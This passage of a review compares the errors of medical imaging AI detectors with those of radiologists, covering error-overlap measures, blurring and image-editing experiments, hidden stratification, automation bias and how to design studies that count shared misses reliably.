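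One of Firestone's examples shows that fairer tests can be disputed too. Zhou and Firestone showed people meaningless-looking patterns that networks had labelled as objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from the networks' labels, they picked the networks' answer more often than expected by chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers challenged the study in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), although the reviewers noted that people's choices were still significantly above chance in the reanalysis. Funke and colleagues cite the dispute as evidence that the choice of pictures and labels can greatly affect how similar people and machines appear.

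Human performance needs the same scrutiny. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Radiologists sometimes overlook an obvious mass, so a detector that misses one may seem alien only because it is being compared with an imagined radiologist who never would.

Firestone thinks that some differences between people and networks remain even when the test is fair. His main example is judging whether two shapes are the same, which people find easy. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on such problems, and all performed at or near chance. Firestone considered other explanations for the networks' failure and judged that the difference was probably deep.

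Funke and colleagues then trained ResNet-50, a much deeper network than those in the earlier study, on the same problems. It reached high accuracy with 28,000 training pictures, but with only 1,000 it still did worse on same-different problems than on spatial ones. This is not a fair comparison of how easily people and networks learn, because people come to the task with a lifetime of visual experience.

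*Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, a reply to critics by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, points out that deep neural networks (DNNs), which have many layers, succeed at same-different problems only when the test pictures resemble the training pictures. The early failures therefore did not prove that such networks could never learn the task, but the networks that later succeeded may have learned it differently from humans.

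Bowers and colleagues object more broadly to judging models by how well they predict people's responses across a large, mixed set of images. A model can score well by relying on clues that only correlate with the ones people use. They want controlled experiments that change one feature at a time, and "severe" tests, which a false claim would probably fail. Measuring overlap in missed cancers is not a severe test of a shared mechanism, because case difficulty, inherited labels or a faulty reference standard could also produce high overlap.

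They also cite low error consistency as a practical reason to doubt that networks resemble people. Among the ten models at the top of Brain-Score, kappa with people was 0.17 on pictures reduced to their edges. This inference from low overlap may be right, but the kappa alone cannot establish it because of the weaknesses described above, including unequal accuracy and inconsistent human answers.

The article drew many published replies. In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), two of whom had helped to introduce error consistency, argue that a good model should predict and explain, and should work on real images. They add that networks change quickly, so today's failures may not last. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value networks because one model can address many aspects of perception at once. In *Comprehensive assessment methods are key to progress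 in deep learning*, Spratling (2023) accepts the criticisms of both the models and the tests but proposes a different remedy.

Other critics questioned the emphasis on failure. Love and Mok, quoted by Bowers and colleagues, see little point in falsifying models that everyone knows are incomplete, and would rather ask which model best fits the data. Bowers and colleagues reply that the answer depends on which data researchers include. They add that controlled experiments also test predictions, and they reject several critics' claim that they want to abandon neural networks.

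A hospital can use the overlap between a detector's misses and experts' misses to predict which cancers the detector will miss without knowing how it works, as long as conditions stay the same. Knowing the cause of the overlap helps the hospital judge whether it will last. If the overlap comes from labels the detector learned from experts, it may shrink when the company retrains the detector on patient outcomes. If it comes from faint images, a better scanner may reduce it.

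### What each explanation predicts

Overlap alone cannot reliably distinguish between explanations that have the same mark in the table below (H for high overlap, L for low overlap). Severity and repeat readings can help to separate them. The patterns in the table are tendencies, and several causes may operate in the same study.

| Explanation | Overlap | Severity of the misses | Repeat readings |
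|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | H | Similar for both, even among easily visible findings | The reader tends to miss the same cases again |
| Shared case difficulty | H | Mostly faint findings, whether minor or serious | The reader and her colleagues often miss the same cases again |
| Inherited labels | H, especially with the experts who supplied the labels | Follows the kinds of finding those experts tend to leave out | The reader repeats her habitual omissions; the detector does not copy her random lapses |
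| Errors in the reference standard | H | No real harm, because the finding was absent | Good readers keep calling the cases negative |
| Different mechanisms | L | Either may miss serious findings that are obvious to the other | The reader keeps finding the cases that the detector misses |
| Reader's lapses | L | The reader's misses include obvious and serious findings | The reader finds many of them the second time |
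| Different thresholds | L, with the smaller set of misses mostly inside the larger | The extra misses are mostly borderline findings, often but not always minor | The extra misses remain until someone changes the threshold |
| Unequal information | L | Depends on which findings need older images or symptoms to recognise | The gap remains until both have the same information |

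## Changing the image or the instructions to test for a shared mechanism

Changing the image can reveal more about how a detector and a radiologist decide than counting their shared misses. If both recognise a tumour by its spiky edge, smoothing that edge should make both start to miss it. Smoothing a feature that neither uses, such as the texture of the chest muscle, should affect neither. If a change affects only one of them, they probably rely on different features.

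This test can also mislead. Most changes remove several features, so the radiologist and the network may both start missing the tumour because each has lost a different clue. If the tumour's edge is removed, a radiologist who normally relies on it may use the tumour's brightness instead and give the same verdict as before. A network may also fail on an altered image because its training included no similar images.

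### Blurring mammograms

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, tested radiologists and networks on blurred mammograms. Any image can be broken down into waves. Broad waves carry the large, smooth areas, while narrow ones carry sharp edges and tiny specks. A low-pass filter weakens the narrow waves:

strength remaining = exp(−D² / (2 × D₀²))

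D is the number of wave cycles per millimetre of breast, and D₀ is the filter's cutoff. The filter reduces a wave at the cutoff to 61 per cent of its strength, and one at twice the cutoff to 14 per cent. The researchers used eight levels of blur and the original, unblurred image.

Ten radiologists each read the same 720 exams once, with each exam at a randomly chosen level of blur, and said whether each breast had cancer. Five copies of GMIC, the network that Jiang and colleagues later tested on Australian mammograms, read every exam at all nine levels. Since no radiologist saw an exam at more than one level, Makino and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effect of the blur from everything else:

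probability of calling cancer = σ(lesion type + case + blur + reader)

The function σ turns the sum into a probability. The blur term shows how much a given level of blur raises or lowers the chance that an observer labels a given type of lesion as cancer. Makino and colleagues call this predictive confidence, and it does not depend on whether the label is correct.

Their other measure, class separability, does. It is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the verdicts on breasts with and without cancer. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the share of cancers flagged minus the share of other breasts flagged. An observer who flags 80 per cent of the cancers and 10 per cent of the other breasts scores 0.7.

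The results differed between microcalcifications and soft-tissue lesions, a group that includes masses, asymmetries and architectural distortions:

| Effect of blurring | Radiologists | Networks trained on sharp images | Networks trained on blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | Confidence and separability fell | Both fell | Both still fell, but slightly less |
| Soft-tissue lesions | Almost no change | Both fell | Confidence fell less; separability held up |

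Makino and colleagues conclude that the networks used fine detail to detect soft-tissue lesions and the radiologists did not. They draw no conclusion about microcalcifications, because blurring affected both the radiologists and the networks. In the preprint of the same title, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) had claimed that the two groups used different fine detail for microcalcifications as well. They based this on the radiologists' separability, which fell at mild levels of blur and then levelled off, while the networks' held steady at first and fell later. The later, more cautious reading seems right, since both groups clearly needed some fine detail to see microcalcifications.

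#### Why the lesion types need separate analysis

If Makino and colleagues had pooled the two types of lesion, radiologists and networks would have looked about equally sensitive to blurring. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Cancers found | Reader, sharp | Reader, blurred | Network, sharp | Network, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microcalcifications | 40 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 50 soft-tissue lesions | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
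| All 100 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |

The reader and the network each lose 20 cancers, but all of the reader's are microcalcifications, while half of the network's are soft-tissue lesions. Makino and colleagues describe their own result as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within subgroups disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined.

#### How strong the evidence is

The result for soft-tissue lesions is based on only 30 cancers. Because the ten radiologists were spread over nine levels of blur, they produced only about 33 readings of these cancers per level, compared with 150 from the five networks. A moderate fall in the radiologists' performance at any one level would therefore be hard to detect.

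The networks may also have failed partly because blurred images were unfamiliar. Networks trained and tested on blurred images separated cancers from other breasts about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp ones, so the blurred images still contained enough information. Makino and colleagues attribute most of the original decline to the mismatch between training and testing images. The original networks had probably learned to rely on detail they did not need, and retraining removed much of the difference between networks and radiologists.

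In another part of the study, seven radiologists marked up to three of the most suspicious regions on each image in 120 exams. The researchers then blurred only the marked regions, only the rest of the image, or all of it. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the marked regions lowered the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. Makino and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks used detail scattered across the breast. But this blurring changes most of the image, so it could have lowered performance even if it removed no clues to the cancer.

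The preprint suggested that networks use the borders of lesions while radiologists use their bright interiors. This idea fits poorly with the results for the marked regions, which should include most of the borders, and the published paper's discussion omits it.

Both network designs in the study date from 2019, so current detectors may behave differently. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) offers some newer evidence that fine detail affects networks. The researchers grouped chest X-rays by how their detail was divided between broad and narrow waves, without using the diagnosis. A network's accuracy varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and mix of diagnoses, sometimes nearly twice as much. The pattern held for three network designs and three findings. But X-rays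 with similar waves may also come from similar scanners or patients, which could explain the variation. The study also had no human readers, so it can't show whether radiologists would struggle with the same groups.

Newer methods could make the original test fairer. Heavier blurring removes more detail but also changes more of the image, so it's hard to tell which effect matters. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which uses everyday photographs, removes one band of spatial frequencies at a time and adjusts the images so each removal changes the pixels by the same amount. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) disrupts shape, texture and colour separately in scientific images, which would help test whether a network and a radiologist use the same kind of clue.

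### Detectors that miss patients without a chest drain

Researchers can sometimes identify a feature to test by looking at the cases a detector missed. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall and can collapse the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which appears as a tube on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain.

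The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a random X-ray with a pneumothorax a higher score than a random one without:

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 |
| All | 0.87 |

About 80 per cent of the cases had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients already treated. (The figures are slightly inconsistent, because the overall AUC should be about 0.91 if the same negative X-rays were used for both groups.) The undrained cases are the dangerous ones, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

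The pattern suggests that the network relied on the chest tube, which radiologists don't need to recognise a pneumothorax. But doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is also easier to see, so size could explain the pattern too. A better test would be to erase the tube from some X-rays and add one to others. If the network depends on the tube, its scores should change, while radiologists who are looking for air around the lung should give the same verdicts.

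*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) also tested whether networks use drains, by changing the mix of patients. Detectors performed significantly differently on men and women, who also differed in how often they had drains. When the researchers balanced the data by drains, the performance difference was no longer significant. This supports the explanation, although a small gap between men and women could remain.

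The labels in ChestX-ray14 add some uncertainty because a program extracted them from written reports. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore repeated its main test on a set of images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax. It reports that newer models that handle both images and text can also fail badly on a particular finding despite good average accuracy.

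### A hip fracture that should have been easy

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) compared a network with five radiologists on 200 hip X-rays with a fracture and 200 without. The network found 95.5 per cent of the fractures, compared with 94.5 per cent for the best radiologist, and raised one false alarm. A radiologist then reviewed the network's nine misses and its false alarm.

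One of the nine was a badly displaced fracture, in which the broken bone had moved well out of line. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call missing it an "inhuman error". The network also got three of six X-rays wrong in patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease, which distorts the bone's internal structure. With only six cases, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent.

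The network may have responded to the displaced fracture it missed, but scored it below the operating threshold. Its AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. If the researchers compared each group with all 200 healthy hips, the missed fracture must have scored higher than at least 193 of them for the AUC to round to 1.000. A radiologist would presumably have been certain of the fracture, so the error still suggests a difference between the network and human experts.

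The network also rarely missed obvious fractures. The earlier paper on chest drains reports that, among 643 hip fractures, a network from the same project found 90 per cent of the subtle ones and 99.6 per cent of the severely displaced ones, as we would expect if subtle fractures are harder for networks as well as people. In the 2022 comparison, the five radiologists had a lower AUC for severely displaced fractures (0.946) than for subtle ones (0.982), but this is probably due to chance, since there were only nine subtle fractures.

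Testing the network on X-rays from another hospital changed its misses much more. At the same threshold, it missed a quarter of the 40 fractures from Stanford, although its AUC was still 0.980. It ranked the X-rays almost as well as before but gave the fractures lower scores. Comparing misses at Stanford might have made the network look very different from radiologists, even though the main problem was a threshold that no longer suited the images.

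### Looking inside the detector

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find out why the network missed the displaced fracture. Grad-CAM produces a saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's score. The maps often highlighted the inner edge of the femoral neck, the narrow part of the thigh bone just below the ball of the hip. This edge is part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that radiologists check for breaks. But the maps rarely highlighted the outer edge, even when it was clearly broken and the network had correctly diagnosed the fracture.

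The network may have missed the displaced fracture because the inner edge could still be mistaken for an intact curve, even though the outer edge was broken. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a single error proves little, but editing other X-rays could test this explanation. If it is right, digitally repairing the inner curve should make the network miss fractures that it now finds, while repairing the outer edge should have little effect. Radiologists should still notice the remaining break in either case.

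Someone who saw only the highlighted Shenton's line in these maps might wrongly conclude that the network examines hips as a radiologist does. A saliency map shows where a network responded but not which feature it used, so maps for two networks could highlight the same spot even if one network responds to an edge and the other to brightness. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also note that saliency methods have known failings, so an uncoloured area may still have affected the score.

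#### Gaze

Researchers can compare saliency maps with recordings of where radiologists look. If a network responds strongly to a region that radiologists never look at, it is worth blurring or covering that region to see what changes. But like saliency maps, gaze recordings don't show what information was used. Many of the radiologists who failed to report the gorilla had looked straight at it.

People can also use information they could not point to. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* studies how people learn to recognise the "gist" of a mammogram, an overall impression that something is wrong. An older mammography network had more trouble recognising cancer from this global signal than from an obvious or subtle tumour. Makino and colleagues' comparison of regions is harder to interpret because radiologists may have used information from outside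 the regions they marked. A network that responds to tissue far from the tumour may therefore be doing something that people also do.

#### Internal features

A network turns an image into long lists of numbers before producing a final score, and researchers can study those numbers directly. In the chest-drain study, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a program group the pneumothorax cases by the numbers just before the final score, without anyone labelling the drains first. In the group with the most errors, 17 per cent of the patients had a drain, compared with 84 per cent in the group with the fewest.

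The same method failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The network detected abnormalities much better in X-rays with metal hardware, such as screws, than in those with joint degeneration, yet hardware appeared in 29 per cent of the high-error group and 26 per cent of the low-error group. Halimi and colleagues suggest that such failures occur because training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant variation between images, so the internal numbers may no longer contain the detail that caused an error.

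Internal features are more informative when they show that a finding has been lost. Many newer systems use a large, general-purpose network to turn an X-ray into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then train a small classifier on the embeddings. If a nodule leaves no trace in the embedding, the classifier can't find it. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports that this happens with small lesions. A nodule 4 millimetres across covers about 0.01 per cent of a chest X-ray. Some of the tests used faint artificial patterns that imitate lung disease, so real lesions might leave a stronger or weaker trace.

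An AI detector could miss a nodule because the signal is lost in its embedding, while a radiologist could miss the same nodule by never looking at that part of the lung. Enlarging that part of the image would help to tell the two causes apart, since it might restore the signal in the embedding, whereas a mark beside the nodule would be enough to help the radiologist.

Some multimodal models write out their reasoning, which can suggest what went wrong when they make an error. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) used this text to classify the visual errors of models available in August 2025. On 50 difficult scans, the best of those models scored 30 per cent and board-certified radiologists scored 83 per cent. However, a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. To check, researchers can remove the feature that the explanation mentions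 and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing the instructions

Multimodal models take written instructions as well as images, so researchers can change either. Removing or replacing the image is a simple way to check whether the answer depends on it. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models to grade mammograms, then replaced each mammogram with a blank image or an unrelated photograph, or removed it. The correct answer was then "none of the above". Two medical models, MedGemma and Lingshu, gave this answer at most 3.7 per cent of the time. Qwen, a general-purpose model, gave it for 68 per cent of the unrelated photographs but never when the image was blank or missing.

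Shuffling the possible answers and adding extra ones changed 48 to 92 per cent of the models' choices, mostly from one wrong answer to another. If such a model and a radiologist both misjudge a mammogram, the match may be no evidence of how either interprets images, because the model might have given the same answer without seeing the image.

Shin's June 2026 study kept the cases the same and changed the instructions. Shin wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding such as a tension pneumothorax, and gave them to four models. When asked to report all significant findings, the models almost always mentioned the life-threatening one. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it 8 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini 9 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 48 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 53 per cent. When asked to report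 only the nodule, none of them mentioned it.

More capable models varied just as widely. In a smaller test with 24 scenarios, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding when asked only about the nodule, although Shin excluded many of its responses because they were empty. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 per cent of cases, even when told not to.

These scenarios were text, so they could not test whether the models overlook things in an image. Shin also pasted yellow stars or faint discs onto chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. When counting, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the objects, but they usually did when asked to describe everything they saw. Two of the 12 original images were not X-rays, but excluding them did not change this result. Language models judged all the answers, and Shin calls for human experts to check them in future work.

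#### Is this like satisfaction of search?

Shin compares the omissions with both inattentional blindness and satisfaction of search. Inattentional blindness is the closer comparison, because it too results from a narrow task. Shin argues that this answers the objection that the models were only following instructions, since people also miss the gorilla because of their instructions. But a person who misses the gorilla does not know it was there, whereas a model told to report only the nodule may have processed the second finding fully and left it out because nobody asked for it.

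In satisfaction of search, by contrast, the reader is supposed to report everything. Shin's experiments did not test this, because they changed the instruction but kept both findings in the scenario. A fair test would always ask for every abnormality and use pairs of X-rays that show the same faint nodule, with an obvious second abnormality in only one of each pair. Radiologists and models would read both versions, with enough time between sessions for the radiologists to forget the first. If the obvious abnormality made both radiologists and models miss the nodule more often, and mostly on the same X-rays, their errors would have more in common than the name.

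The researchers could also test whether people and models miss findings for a similar reason. In Hollingworth and colleagues' experiment, stopping early was associated with more misses. Shin found a similar pattern in the models, which left out the dangerous finding most often when their answers were shortest. When answers were longer, the Claude models included it, but the OpenAI models still left it out. Asking a model to keep looking after it finds the obvious abnormality would show whether stopping early causes the misses.

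When researchers can access a model's internal features, they could also train a simple classifier to recognise the faint nodule from those features. If the classifier finds a nodule that the model does not report, the image analysis has preserved the finding and the omission happens later. That would be more like a radiologist noticing a nodule and dismissing it than never looking at it.

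## How to design a comparison that could settle the question

Editing images can help explain why a detector misses a tumour, but researchers first need a reliable count of the tumours that both the detector and the readers miss. All the studies described so far leave that count in some doubt, often because follow-up was short or the readers had seen the detector's marks. Most of these faults have known remedies, although the shortage of positive cases is expensive to fix.

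### Follow patients long enough to find the joint misses

Doctors mostly biopsy women who have been recalled after screening. If researchers don't track women after the screening visit, they will know about the cancers that radiologists found but almost none of those they missed.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography detector on images from 115,973 British women. They followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screen. The original screen had found 876 cancers. Another 336 came to light between screens, and 789 at the next screen. The published detection rates imply these counts:

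| Cancers included | Total | Missed at screening | Missed by the detector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen | 876 | 0 | about 76 | 0 |
| Found within 39 months | 2,001 | 1,125 | about 919 | about 843 |

In the top row, the radiologists look perfect and the detector's sensitivity is 91 per cent. With full follow-up, the detector's sensitivity is 54 per cent, and joint misses number about 843, compared with 517 expected by chance. The overlap ratio is 1.6, close to the maximum of 1.8 possible with those miss rates.

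Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, show that this bias disappears gradually. They scored the same Swedish radiologists' readings against four lengths of follow-up, and the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 93 per cent with 12 months to 73 with 24, 54 with 36 and 33 with 48. Three detectors looked worse than the radiologists when follow-up was short and about as good at 36 months, which Schurz and colleagues consider the shortest period that does not favour the radiologists. *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar effect in Britain. When many interval cancers were missing from the data, a detector's sensitivity ranged from 1.4 per cent lower than the first reader's to 0.8 per cent higher. When the data were more complete, it was 2.5 to 7.6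 per cent higher.

Long follow-up also adds cancers that nobody could have seen on the original mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the original mammograms for 119 Swiss interval cancers and found nothing abnormal in 82. Counting all 82 as joint misses would exaggerate the similarity between radiologists and detectors, but leaving them all out would discard any cancers that only a detector can see. Researchers should therefore report the overlap with and without these cancers, and the people who judge visibility should not be the readers in the comparison.

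A detection should also count only if the mark is in the right place. Kelly and colleagues' detector marked the exact lesion in only 58 per cent of the women it flagged who later had an interval cancer. The other flags may have been false alarms that were right by chance, and counting them as detections could hide cancers that both the detector and the human experts missed.

### Check some of the cases that nobody flagged

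When a specialist's grade is the reference standard, researchers often save money by grading only the suspicious cases. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Screening Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Using a Semi-automated Deep Learning Algorithm Assisted Approach*. Their detector flagged 480 of 33,115 retinal photographs. Human graders then checked all 480, another 624 photographs from the same people, and a random 1,500 of the roughly 31,900 that the detector had called negative. The graders found 191 true detections and 7 misses, and the paper reports a sensitivity of 97 per cent.

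But each miss in the random sample represents about 21 in the whole collection, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the 7 misses came from that sample. If only one did, the true sensitivity would be about 88 per cent, and if all 7 did, it would be about 57 per cent. In later years of the project, the graders checked no randomly chosen negatives, so they could find a miss only if the detector had flagged another photograph of the same person.

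A Spanish study shows the opposite danger, which is to treat every disagreement as a miss by the detector. Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025), in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, describe a hospital where general practitioners (GPs) screened 22,962 patients with the detector's proposal in front of them. In 180 cases the detector proposed no referral and the GP referred the patient anyway. On second-level grading, 150 of the 180 (83 per cent) had no apparent retinopathy and 12 had only a mild form. Two had moderate disease. One had a grade of severe, but an ophthalmologist who looked again found no sign of disease and Pinto and colleagues put the grade down to a data error. (The other 15 were presumably ungradable, although the paper prints 29.)

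Nobody checked the patients whom both the detector and the GP had cleared, so this comparison could not reveal cases that both had missed. Pinto and colleagues stress that the GPs never caught a sight-threatening case that the detector had missed. However, the GPs were a weak check on the detector, as they had referred only 43 per cent in an earlier test on 30 patients who needed a referral.

A sound study would grade every case flagged by the AI detector or the human experts, plus a random sample of the cases neither flagged, weighted to represent all the unflagged cases. The graders should not know who flagged which cases.

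### Have readers judge before they see the detector's output

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured how much a detector's advice changes what readers miss. Ten readers from Britain's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial detector's marks on the screen. The set included 14 cancers that the detector had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for those 14 was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the detector. A typical reader therefore shared 29 per cent of the detector's misses when working alone and 61 per cent after seeing its output.

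The journal *Radiology* published the full study in July 2026, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for the drop. Part of the drop may have occurred because the readers became more reluctant to recall anyone, which would also have made them miss more cancers. They recalled fewer healthy women the second time, even among those the detector had wrongly marked. Because everyone read unaided first, the design cannot separate this reluctance from the detector's influence. Hall (2026) adds in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience working with AI.

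An earlier experiment found an even larger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 46 per cent of mammograms correctly, down from 82 per cent, and inexperienced radiologists rated 20 per cent correctly, down from 80 per cent.

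Advice can also make the overlap look too small. In Sossavi and colleagues' staged double readings, second readers dismissed 13 correct flags, all of which came from the detector. (Four radiologists read every case, so these flags may involve fewer than 13 cancers.) Distrust of machines cannot fully explain this, because in six of the 13 readings the radiologist did not know that the marks came from a detector. Treating the final verdicts as independent would give 13 readings in which the detector found a cancer and the radiologist missed it, although a radiologist working alone might have found some of them.

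Models that accept text can copy people too. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a language model gave all of a clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it answered after the clinician, and 3 per cent when it answered first. The model's input should therefore leave out the radiologist's report and any notes that hint at the verdict.

### Match the thresholds and the information

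Unequal miss rates limit how high kappa can go, so researchers should set the detector's threshold so that its miss rate roughly matches the readers' average. They should choose the threshold on separate cases from the same clinics and machines. When Schurz and colleagues chose thresholds on images from Philips machines and applied them to images from GE machines, the detectors found 13 to 33 per cent fewer cancers. Applying GE thresholds to Philips images raised false alarms by 63 to 442 per cent. The age of the images also matters. Kelly and colleagues set their first thresholds on images from about 2016. When they ran the detector at two London services in 2023, it flagged 11 to 12 per cent of women, while the first human readers recalled 4 to 5 per cent.

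Using one matched threshold allows a fair comparison but doesn't explain the misses. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* tested a more cautious setting on a detector that had missed cases of both diabetic retinopathy and macular degeneration. The new setting recovered some of the missed retinopathy cases for little extra work. It recovered few of the missed macular degeneration cases, although doctors had to review many more photographs. Publishing the four counts at several thresholds would show how many joint misses disappear after a small change and how many remain at a very low threshold, which would mean the detector barely responded to the disease in those cases.

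The readers and the detector should also have the same information. Readers could first record a verdict on the current image alone, which allows a fair comparison with an image-only detector. They could then see the patient's older images and symptoms and record a second verdict, which shows what the detector would add in a clinic.

A woman's first screen is a natural version of this test, because she has no earlier mammogram. At first screens, Kelly and colleagues' detector recalled 7.1 per cent of women, while the first reader recalled 11.8 per cent, and the detector found slightly more cancers. At later screens, the detector recalled more women than the readers did. Older images probably help radiologists dismiss harmless findings, but age may also explain some of the difference, because women at their first screen tend to be younger.

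### Use several readers and fix the severity scale in advance

To tell whether the overlap between a detector's misses and a reader's is unusual, a study must also measure the overlap between readers. At least three or four readers should therefore judge every positive case separately, then judge some of the cases again at least six weeks later to show how many of their misses are lapses. The cases should be mixed gradually into the readers' ordinary work, because readers miss more cancers when cancer is rare.

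Existing screening records rarely allow this comparison. Kelly and colleagues had two human readings for most women, but at four of the five services the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. Only the remaining service, with 455 cancers, could provide a baseline from independent readings.

Researchers should also choose the severity scale before anyone knows which cases the detector and the humans missed, and the scale needs enough grades to separate the cases. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with the detector. The new arrangement missed 40 cancers that two human readers had caught, 35 of them high-risk (88 per cent), and caught 231 that the two readers had missed, 215 of them high-risk (93 per cent). Chance could easily produce that gap. Because about nine in ten of these cancers were high-risk, the category cannot show much about which misses are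 worse.

### Compare cases of similar difficulty

Some overlap will remain simply because certain tumours are hard to see. To find out how much, researchers can divide the cancers into groups, or strata, by size and conspicuity, and examine the overlap within each. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio then pools the results:

pooled odds ratio = sum of (a × d / n) / sum of (b × c / n)

In each stratum, a is the number of cancers both miss, b the number only the detector misses, c the number only the reader misses, d the number both find, and n the total.

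The earlier example of hard and easy cancers, scaled up to 1,000, shows what this achieves:

| | Both miss | Only detector misses | Only reader misses | Both find | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 128 | 32 | 32 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Easy | 2 | 38 | 38 | 722 | 1.0 |
| All, without strata | 130 | 70 | 70 | 730 | 19.4 |

The pooled odds ratio is (5.12 + 1.805) / (5.12 + 1.805), or exactly 1, because the AI detector and the human experts have nothing in common except that the same cancers are hard for both. The crude odds ratio of 19.4 suggests a strong resemblance only because it ignores this shared difficulty.

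Real strata will never separate the cases so neatly. If "small" tumours range from 3 to 10 millimetres, difficulty still varies within the group and the pooled ratio will stay above 1. It helps to compare that ratio with the pooled ratio for pairs of readers, who face the same leftover variation. Conspicuity ratings must come from people who are not readers in the study, because otherwise a reader's miss would help to place the cancer in the "hard" group. The pooled ratio can also hide differences between strata, so the study should report each stratum's table beside it.

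The number of strata has to stay small. Even with 115,973 women, Kelly and colleagues could not tell whether the detector or the first reader was more sensitive in the most deprived tenth of areas. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 10 percentage points in favour of the reader to 24 in favour of the detector.

### How many cases a study needs

Suppose a detector and a reader each miss 10 per cent of cancers. If their misses are independent, they will both miss the same 1 per cent, so researchers need 1,000 cancers to expect 10 joint misses. Finding that many cancers would mean screening 100,000 people at a prevalence of 1 per cent, or about 167,000 women at the 0.6 per cent that Sossavi and colleagues assume for breast screening.

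With ten joint misses expected, chance alone would usually produce between 5 and 16, so such a study could detect a doubling of the overlap but not an increase of a quarter. If the true kappa were 0.3, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.4. Comparing the detector's kappa with the readers' own is harder still, because both are uncertain.

Klein and colleagues recommend planning the study by simulation. Researchers choose the two accuracies and the kappa they expect, then generate thousands of simulated studies in which one party copies the other just often enough to produce that kappa. The spread of the results shows how precise a real study of the same size would be.

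Researchers can link a screening archive to a cancer registry, pull out every cancer that appeared during follow-up, and add enough healthy cases to keep the readers' task realistic. The readers then do not have to look at 100,000 sets of images. The archive still has to cover a large population, because a collection of cancers that hospitals already know about may leave out the ones everybody missed.

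#### A proposed hospital audit

Amoei and colleagues want every hospital to measure how much a language model's errors overlap with its clinicians' errors, using its own patients, before it adopts the model. A clinician records a diagnosis and plan, a fixed version of the model receives the same information, and evaluators sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the clinician right, only the model right, and both wrong. As far as they knew, nobody had published such a table for unaided clinicians and a language model at the hospital planning to use it.

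Their paper illustrates the audit with invented figures. In 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8 per cent, only the model in 6 per cent, and both in 1.5 per cent. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5 per cent and the model's 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent of cases. The 1.5 per cent in the example is 2.1 times that.

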